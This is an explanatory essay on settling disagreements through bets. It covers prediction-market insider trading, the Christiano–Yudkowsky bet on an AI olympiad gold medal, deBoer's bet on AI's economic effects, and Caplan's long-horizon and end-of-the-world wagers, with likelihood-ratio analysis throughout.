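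A trade based on inside information can make the price more accurate. Suppose an official knows that a secret operation will take place tomorrow and buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 7 cents. The price rises to 20 cents, which is closer to the truth. The official spends $700 and collects $10,000, so the sellers lose $9,300. Their estimate of about 7% was reasonable, but they were betting against someone who knew the answer. The result also doesn't show whose theory of foreign policy was better.

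A ban on trading by insiders would make the bet fairer but keep their knowledge out of the price. To enforce it, an exchange needs to check identities, which removes the privacy many users want. The American regulator also has little power over the overseas exchange where Polymarket took the Paris bets.

When an announcement has a fixed date, the exchange can close trading early. Basis Desk's *Polymarket Probes Suspicious Election Poll Bets* (2026) reports that Polymarket opened an investigation in November 2026 after a user placed large bets an hour before the release of a New York Times/Siena poll and made over $77,000. Closing trading a day before the release would have blocked those bets, but anyone who saw the poll two days ahead could still have profited. The price would also have been out of date for a day.

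Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated whether insiders might change decisions to profit from bets on them. One argued that an official who can bet anonymously has a reason to choose the most surprising option, because the contract on it is cheapest. Another replied that traders would expect this and offer worse prices. The first reader answered that worse prices would reduce the temptation but not remove it, and would also make the forecast less accurate. A third thought a careful insider would prefer small, frequent profits on unsurprising decisions, which are harder to detect. That is probably true of insiders who want to keep their jobs, but a single large payout could tempt someone who doesn't expect another chance.

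### Why national and global figures are harder to game

Someone with a hairdryer might change the outcome of a bet on one thermometer. Changing the American poverty rate by a tenth of a percentage point would mean moving about 340,000 people across the poverty line, or getting the Census Bureau to miscount them. One false reading also has almost no effect on a global average temperature. If 5,000 stations counted equally, heating one of them by 5°C for an hour would raise a six-year average, such as the one in James Annan's climate bet, by about 0.00000002°C.

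A government has more power over its national figures than any bettor does. An official whose career depends on the poverty rate could give $60 to every family that is $50 below the poverty line and nothing to families much further below it. The rate would fall, but the poorest families would be as poor as before. This is an example of Goodhart's law that doesn't involve a bet.

Adding up many places also hides the effect two people may be arguing about. Suppose one thinks a clean-air rule will cut lung-disease deaths by 20% in a city with 2% of the country's patients, and the other thinks it will do nothing. If the first is right, the national total would fall by 0.4%. If that total normally varies by 2% from year to year, a bet on it would be hard to game, but they would learn almost nothing from it.

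The city's own death rate would separate their forecasts much better, but a few hospitals supply the data, so changing one record would affect the result more. They could instead name twenty cities in advance, ten with the rule and ten without, and bet on the difference between the median changes in the two groups. No single hospital could easily decide the result, though the bettors would first have to agree which cities were comparable.

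## The mathematics-olympiad bet on the speed of AI progress

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, had trouble finding any measure on which their forecasts differed much. Both expected AI to surpass people eventually. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with AI changing the economy for some years before it far exceeded human abilities, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump at around the human level. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had been having versions of this argument since 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would arrive gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had.

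### Looking for a disagreement

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the question at length online in November 2021 and looked for something to bet on. If the jump comes only at around the human level, the years before it look much the same on either view. If it does come, there may be no time left to settle the bet. Kirkpatrick Sale had a similar problem when he bet dollars on the collapse of the dollar. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recalls that they also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

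Yudkowsky named several outcomes that he thought fitted Christiano's theory better than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a world economy that doubles within four years, and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected such an expensive model only after people had already faced the dangers of AI. According to the LessWrong copy of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four such years could produce total growth of as little as 46%, well short of doubling.

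Yudkowsky also cited EfficientZero, an AI program that had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. If that was true, he thought it contradicted Christiano's view outright, because the AI company DeepMind had put substantial effort into that kind of problem. But Christiano's claim was about crowded fields, where many people compete and each advance tends to be small. The two men had no agreed way to decide whether a field was crowded enough to count.

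The search for a bet was harder still because Yudkowsky thought the future was difficult to predict and so spread his probabilities widely. He said it would be very hard to find anything that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely. The outcome of such a bet would have had a likelihood ratio of 3 either way.

They settled on mathematics after Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI passed the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The challenge was to build a program that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. Another participant pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16%.

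### The terms

On each of two days, IMO contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. Christiano at first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He then went through ten past papers and considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on them. He thought it might win gold on two and could conceivably do so on four more. He also found that he had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8% and kept the 4% for the harder feat of an AI solving the hardest problem on the paper.

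In February 2022 Christiano wrote up the terms of the bet. He gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI winning gold at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The developers had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to keep to the Grand Challenge's time limits. Both men ignored the challenge's requirement that the developers publish the program. Yudkowsky would get nothing for a silver or bronze, because Christiano thought those more likely, at perhaps 20%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

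Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credit instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. One bit corresponds to doubling the odds.

The end date was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required a program built before the July 2025 contest. On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a newer program could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

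He later added rules on the Manifold page, before anyone knew the result. Only complete solutions would count. The program could write many drafts and select one to submit, but the company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. If attempts at the 2025 paper had counted until the end of the year, he would have put the probability at 10% instead of 8%.

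### Two gold scores

OpenAI announced on July 19, 2025 that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the olympiad's coordinators marked Google's solutions. OpenAI did not enter. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists marked its proofs.

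| Christiano's condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Yes, by official marking | Yes, by OpenAI's graders |
| Four and a half hours a day | Yes, according to Google | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Built before the contest | Presumed: announced within a week | Presumed: announced within a week |
| No choosing the best of many attempts | No independent check | No independent check |

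The last row depends on trust. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said it "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used or whether people helped, according to The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a mediocre student team might reach gold if its leader gave it extra days, offered hints, submitted only its best answers, or quietly withdrew it after a failure.

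Tao's objection is a good reason not to compare the models directly with teenagers. It matters less for the bet, because Christiano had decided beforehand which kinds of help to allow. His rules permitted exploring several solutions in parallel, for example, as Google's model did. He confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and the Manifold contract resolved "yes".

Under other terms, the bet could have had the opposite result. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a contract, with $1 million in trading, that would pay only if the Grand Challenge or a related prize had a winner. Traders priced "yes" at 0.1 cents, perhaps because of the requirement to publish the program, which Yudkowsky had called a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

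At the 2026 olympiad, Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores under official grading, a result only seven of 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

### A likelihood ratio of two

Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so a gold favours Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should raise their estimate for Yudkowsky's view to 67%. Four years without a gold would have favoured Christiano's view by 0.92 to 0.84 and lowered that estimate to 48%. In 2022 the same observer would have put the chance of a gold at 12%, so the bet was very likely to take four years and shift the estimate by two percentage points.

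Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his beliefs. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second slightly more than doubles them. He added that his beliefs would move somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened.

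In the same post he listed reasons why they would learn little about their main dispute from the bet. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the bet was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. He called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

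It is hard to see why such a test should raise the chance of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. Christiano answered partly that losing would suggest he was too sure of his picture of the future in general. That is a sensible lesson, but it is more about his confidence than about whether AI advances in jumps.

### Where the two numbers came from

Neither man derived his number from his theory of AI progress. Yudkowsky said he had doubled the Metaculus forecast. Christiano doubled his figure within a week after reading old exam papers, without any news about AI. If Christiano had bet on his first estimate of 4%, the likelihood ratio would have been 4, although his theory was the same.

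Christiano made a similar point on Manifold just before the 2025 contest. He had competed in the olympiad himself, and thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well. He also thought Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most. These were only part of his explanation, since public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

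Someone could also believe in smooth progress and still think a gold fairly likely. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would put the probability above 16%, which made him uneasy about the bet. Suppose believers in smooth progress would have said 4%, 8% or 30%, depending on how hard they thought the problems were, while believers in jumps would have said 8%, 16% or 30%. If each answer is equally common within its group, the averages are 14% and 18%. A gold would then favour jumps by only 1.3 to 1, raising an undecided observer's probability for that theory from 50% to 56%. One reader of the 2022 post proposed a ratio of 1.05, and Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable not to update much.

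The result also depended on luck in which problems the exam contained. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one earlier exam since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30, so Epoch AI concludes that the gold showed better reliability but no clearly new ability.

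The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more impressed. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he argues that the method mattered more than the medal because general-purpose language models wrote the proofs without outside tools. He and Epoch AI could both be right, since a model can use a new method on problems that are not especially hard. But the bet was only about the medal, so its result doesn't show how hard the problems were or how general the method was.

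### A question closer to the dispute

Christiano had suggested a better question during the original conversation, asking whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, because a sudden jump could take AI past the best human contestants. Both models solved five problems. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50%, that result would have favoured Christiano by 0.80/0.50, or 1.6 to 1. Combined with the 2 to 1 ratio in Yudkowsky's favour from the gold, it would have left Yudkowsky ahead by only 1.25 to 1.

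The best reported AI scores rose by one problem a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The rise looks smooth, but the 2024 score came from specialised programs that took two to three days. The maximum score is also 42, so the scores can't show a jump beyond that level.

Mowshowitz did not consider the bet a clear win for Yudkowsky, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, the sixth, and it didn't. But Christiano had given a separate probability for gold, and he lost on that. He also can't claim much credit for the sixth problem, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8% against Christiano's 4%, AI's failure to solve it would have favoured Christiano by a likelihood ratio of only 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04 to 1.

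Much of the change in forecasts also came long before the medal. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, the median forecast for an AI gold moved from 2043 to 2029 between July 2021 and July 2022. He writes that by 2025, many people put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%, the estimate Christiano had planned to adopt if he lost.

In his main comment on the bet, from 2022, Yudkowsky stressed that he and Christiano had reached it only after he had named several outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view. By the time the result came in, one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet from 2023, with real money and a named adjudicator. Michael Vassar, who bet against an AI gold, asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets "into people actually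 updating".

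## Bets on whether AI will transform the economy

Many sceptics accept that AI is getting better at exams such as the mathematics olympiad but doubt that it will soon change how most people live, so some of them would rather bet on economic statistics. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer published *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

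DeBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 14, 2029. He was tired of predictions that nobody could yet check, and wrote that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. The economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him explaining that he chose economic indicators because they are more or less objective. "AGI" and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition, so people can keep changing what counts as reaching them.

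### Seventeen conditions in one bet

DeBoer defined "normal" by seventeen conditions and would lose the bet if any one failed. Ehrlich and Schneider's 1995 list consisted of fifteen separate bets, so one wrong forecast would have cost them only $1,000.

The table groups deBoer's conditions roughly as he did. The prices, taken from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* on April 19, 2026, show how likely traders thought each condition was to hold.

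| Group | What must be true on February 14, 2029 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| Labour market | At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| Labour market | No "occupational category" has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Growth | GDP after inflation is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Growth | Output per hour has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% in all | 78% |
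| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Prices and markets | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| Companies | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
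| White-collar work | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
| White-collar work | The median wage in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by at most 60% after inflation | 92% |
| White-collar work | Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 1 (one person has everything), is below 0.60 | 92% |
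| Inequality | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Inequality | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Inequality | Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are far from recent experience. Output per hour would have to grow by more than 6% a year to rise by more than 20% in three years. It grew by 2.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer.

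The terms don't name a data source for the inequality measures or allow for publication delays. The Census Bureau publishes each year's household incomes the following September, so the 2028 figures won't be available on the day the bet ends. These omissions would probably not matter because the limits are so wide. A Gini coefficient of 0.49 is below 0.60 whichever year it describes.

### Why the whole list is riskier than its parts

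A bet that requires all seventeen conditions to hold can be risky even if each one is very likely. If each had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all seventeen holding would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 84%.

Traders in Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* priced the full set at 60% on February 18, 2026 and 61% on February 23. Multiplying the seventeen single prices in the table gives only 8%. The difference in dates doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two lowest single prices were already 71% and 78% on Manifold on March 8.

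This is mostly because the conditions are correlated. A disaster that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably break several other limits too. Some conditions also nearly repeat others. For example, if output per hour rises by no more than 20%, GDP can rise by more than 35% only if the total hours Americans work rise by more than 12.5%.

The prices on the individual conditions imply that, on average, 2.3 of the seventeen will fail. If there is a 39% chance that any fail, then about six fail on average when any do (2.3/0.39). Traders were therefore pricing in a small chance of a general upheaval, plus some extra risk on the weakest conditions.

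A simple model comes close to the market's figure. The prices of the fifteen conditions other than jobs by occupation and output per hour average 88%. Suppose there is a 12% chance of an upheaval that makes all seventeen conditions fail, and that without one, only the jobs and output conditions can fail. To match their prices, these two must hold without an upheaval with probabilities of 0.71/0.88 = 81% and 0.78/0.88 = 89%. The chance that all seventeen hold is then 0.88 × 0.81 × 0.89, or 63%.

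The prices on individual conditions may also be too low. One trader thought that no condition except the one on occupations had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If so, almost all of deBoer's risk comes from that one badly worded condition. Mispricing of this size can persist because buying at 89% to collect 100% in 2029 is a small return for locking up play money for three years.

### What counts as an occupational category

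The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies jobs at several levels. The broadest has 23 major groups, such as legal occupations, and the narrowest has 867 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. DeBoer wrote "occupational category" without saying which level he meant. One trader on Manifold assumed he meant the major groups, but another replied that the Bureau's manual uses "category" for a lower level.

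The choice of categories could decide the bet. If each category independently had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs within three years for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% with 23 groups and 58% with 867 occupations. With 867, deBoer would probably lose even if AI had no effect. Small occupations are also more likely to shrink by half, and their survey estimates are less reliable. Kling called the condition rash because some little sub-category might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

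Statisticians can change the size of a job category by reclassifying jobs. A trader pointed out that the Bureau had expected employment in healthcare support to grow by 23% from 2014 to 2024, but it grew by 88%. Part of that growth came from a revision that moved personal care aides into the group. Another revision is planned for 2028, before the bet would end.

DeBoer could have specified the major groups, excluded occupations with fewer than a million workers, or named a few occupations in advance. A bet that the number of translators will halve would be a fair test of what AI does to translators, but the odds that *some* occupation will halve depend partly on how many occupations there are.

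### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander declined the three-year bet but proposed a longer one. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few years more. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote. This is a counter-offer because it changes the end date, although the blog describes it as accepting the bet on a condition. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the two men have agreed on terms.

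According to TBPN Digest, DeBoer saw the reply as a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge is unfair to Alexander, whose stated forecasts were slower than that. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He also says that when *AI 2027* appeared, he gave only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario.

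He then gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI's arrival, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. Companies have to adopt the technology, and he expects regulation to cause much of the delay. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and is doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Later arrival with faster adoption would add a little to that, but deBoer's deadline is almost two years earlier, which lowers the chance.

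The three-year bet would therefore have been a poor test of their disagreement. Suppose a follower of Alexander saw an 80% chance that all seventeen conditions would hold until 2029, and a follower of deBoer saw a 90% chance. A win for deBoer would have a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which would move an undecided observer only from 50% to 53%. At even stakes, Alexander would also have been betting on something he thought unlikely.

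A better opponent for deBoer would have been Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Precariat Musings quotes his prediction, made that same month, that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. If someone who believed that gave the seventeen conditions a 30% chance of holding, compared with deBoer's 90%, a win for deBoer would have favoured his view by 3 to 1.

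Alexander's proposal, "the same bet for 2036", would need different limits. A 20% rise in output per hour would be extraordinary over three years, but over ten it is only 1.8% a year. If output per hour kept growing at its 2025 rate of 2.7%, it would be up 31% after ten years, and deBoer would lose even if AI hadn't transformed the economy. To allow the same yearly growth as the three-year bet, the ten-year limit would have to be about 84%.

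### Losing to a recession, winning through a revolution

None of the seventeen conditions mentions AI. A war, a pandemic or a financial crash could break several limits, and deBoer would have to pay. When readers thought 18% unemployment absurdly high, he replied on Kling's blog that the rate had recently reached 15% "due to an entirely non-AI reason", meaning the pandemic in spring 2020. He had found it hard to choose thresholds that some other catastrophe would not break.

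DeBoer's solution was to set very wide limits, which protect him from ordinary recessions but also let him win after changes that most people would call enormous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment* summarises a well-known scenario from Citrini, a financial research firm, in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and company profits until demand collapses. By June 2028 in that scenario, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The index never passes 8,000, so it ends at least 28% below its level of 6,847 when Mowshowitz wrote. Neither figure comes near deBoer's limits of 18% for unemployment and 60% for the index.

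DeBoer also argues that the internet and the smartphone changed society profoundly, yet American productivity and GDP grow today at nearly the same rates as in the mid-1990s. If so, the conditions of his bet would not have captured the internet's effects. He could win in 2029 because AI was useless or because it was as important as the internet, and the result would not show which.

### Unemployment above 8% in 2027

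A lower threshold would detect smaller effects of AI, but a recession would also be more likely to cross it. In May 2025, Vasco Grilo, who mostly thinks of AI as a normal technology, made such a bet with David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to an organisation of Grilo's choice. Both break even if the probability of unemployment averaging more than 8% is one third.

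Past unemployment rates suggest how often Manheim would win without any help from AI. Average unemployment was above 8% in eight of the 77 years from 1948 to 2024, or about 10%. A better estimate counts only years with low unemployment, like 2025, when the rate was a little above 4%. From 1948 to 2022, the average was below 5% in 26 years, and it was above 8% two years after three of them (1973, 2007 and 2018). That is about 12%, though with so few cases it is a rough guide.

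Manheim's bet therefore made sense only if he expected large job losses from AI or thought a recession was much more likely than usual. He gave both reasons, citing short AI timelines and his pessimism about American economic policy. Suppose a believer in rapid job losses accepts the 12% for recessions and adds an independent 25% chance that AI pushes unemployment above 8%. The total is 1 − 0.88 × 0.75 = 34%. A sceptic who puts the chance from AI at 1% gets 13%. High unemployment in 2027 would then be 2.6 times as likely on the believer's view as on the sceptic's, but if it was clear that an ordinary recession had caused it, the ratio would fall to about 1.

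Manheim thought that if AI companies kept doing well, they would probably displace workers, and if they faltered, the stock market would crash and weaken the economy. Unemployment could therefore exceed 8% either because AI had transformed the economy or because AI companies had faltered, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

Manheim also said that the terms were close to fair by his own estimates, and that he mainly wanted his pessimism on the record. A reader objected that the public learns more from bets when both sides expect a clear profit. But Manheim's remark was useful because it implied that his probability was about one third.

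The data rule was less satisfactory because the terms don't cover missing figures. The unemployment rate has to come from FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In September 2025 Manheim raised the possibility that data collection would stop for political reasons, and suggested choosing an arbiter or calling off the bet. Ten days later a government shutdown began, which left October 2025 without an unemployment rate.

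### Can the terms isolate AI?

The bet could include a clause that counts a breach only if AI mostly caused it, but an adjudicator would then have to decide why millions of people had lost their jobs, which economists may argue over for years. Companies could also mislead the adjudicator. DeBoer suspects that they blame AI for job cuts to hide bloat or poor planning.

Bettors could also require high unemployment and high output together, because output usually falls in a recession. This works better, but both can occur without AI causing them, as in 2011, when American output was above its 2007 level while unemployment averaged 8.9%. The bettors could instead compare occupations that AI can largely do with similar ones that it can't, though they would have to agree on both lists beforehand.

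The best solution may be to choose an indicator that ordinary disasters would push in the opposite direction from AI. In the comments on Grilo's post, Thomas Kwa suggested betting on whether global energy consumption would rise by 25% within a single year before 2035. Wars and recessions would make that less likely. According to Kwa, the median AI expert gave it a 30% chance and the median superforecaster less than 1%. Such a rise would therefore favour the experts' view by more than 30 to 1, while its absence would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.99/0.70).

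Grilo offered to risk $12,000 against $4,000 that it would not happen, which gave Kwa a break-even probability of 25%. Kwa thought the terms slightly favourable to him but turned them down because he had no strong view on short timelines and expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely. The indicator could also miss a transformation, because AI could replace many office workers without using that much more energy.

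### Caplan and Karnofsky on gross world product

Bryan Caplan made a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which direct money to charitable causes. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

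Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible "according to Bryan Caplan" that real gross world product was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust the payment for consumer prices. The loser must pay and concede publicly within three months of the result becoming clear.

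Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he needs a one-in-six chance of winning (1,000/6,000) to break even on average, and Caplan needs a five-in-six chance. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

World output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew by 7.2% a year, or if it grew by an ordinary 3% a year until 2039 and then by about 21% a year for five years. The distant end date therefore lets Karnofsky win on a late transformation, which a three-year bet would miss. But he would also win if a nuclear war halved world output, since the terms don't require AI to be the cause. And Caplan would win if AI raised output to three and a half times its starting level, even though that would mean growth of 6.5% a year for two decades.

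### Caplan as his own judge

The bettors had good reason to want a judge, because they mean gross world product "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Official statistics might omit some of what AI produces. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that make huge quantities of things for their own purposes without selling them. Caplan promises to count such production. A strict rule based on official figures would be harder to dispute but might miss the change Karnofsky is betting on.

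Making Caplan the judge costs nothing, and he knows what he and Karnofsky meant. He might be biased, but the word "plausible" partly offsets that risk, because Karnofsky doesn't have to prove that output quadrupled. Unlike the anonymous voters on Polymarket's disputes, Caplan also has a public reputation for paying what he owes.

Caplan would lose $5,000 and his perfect record by ruling against himself. This could bias him even if he is honest, since people tend to demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. The terms also don't specify how likely something must be to count as "plausible". If Caplan came to think there was a 20% chance that output had quadrupled, he could defend ruling either way. He held Mark Steyn to the exact terms of an earlier bet when Britain left the European Union a month after the deadline, but the exact terms of this bet leave the decision to him.

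Caplan chose three backup adjudicators for the bet: Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma. They name a winner if either man dies or becomes incapacitated, although no money then changes hands. Letting Karnofsky choose one of them and having the panel decide from the start would have been safer. The parties could also have defined "plausible" as at least a 25% chance in the panel's view.

The death clause slightly favours Caplan. A catastrophe large enough to halve world output might well kill one of the two men, which would cancel the debt even though Karnofsky had won. If Karnofsky gives a boom a 15% chance and a collapse 5%, and expects the clause to cancel payment in half of all collapses, his expected profit falls from $200 (0.20 × $5,000 − 0.80 × $1,000) to $75 (0.175 × $5,000 − 0.80 × $1,000). A boom might also make him so rich that $5,000 would hardly matter to him.

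Manheim is in the opposite position. He called his bet a hedge, because money would be worth more to him if his economic pessimism proved right. The stakes go to charity, so the hedge protects his chosen cause more than him, but the same reasoning applies because donations are likely to be scarcer in a recession.

### Paying someone who expects the end of the world

Someone who bets that AI will kill everybody can't collect if they're right, so the optimist has to pay first. Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces a second one with Greg Colbourn on the same terms. Caplan paid Colbourn $250. If biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on January 1, 2030, Colbourn will pay him back $500, adjusted for inflation.

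The arrangement works like a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives, so its value depends on how long the loan lasts. Take a pessimist who discounts future money by 5% a year after inflation. A repayment of $500 in four years is worth $411 today, so receiving $250 now is a good deal if the chance of extinction before repayment is above 39% (1 − 250/411). With twelve years to repay, as Yudkowsky had, that threshold would be only about 10%.

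Caplan would double his money in under four years instead of twelve, which he calls a much better deal for himself. He also argues that people who took such pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years. That follows only if they are nearly certain of extinction and want to spend the money on pleasure. Someone who puts the risk at 30% thinks they will probably live to repay the debt, and may prefer to spend their time and money trying to prevent the disaster.

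Colbourn has bet much more elsewhere, in a wager for €10,000. In the discussion of that bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*, he says he wanted to show how serious he was and that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact. He had offered to bet up to $250,000.

The risk of default grows with the size of a prepaid bet. Escrow would defeat the purpose, because the pessimist needs to spend the money before the deadline. The optimist could instead ask for a claim on the pessimist's house. The pessimist could keep living there, and the optimist could recover the debt if the world still existed in 2030.
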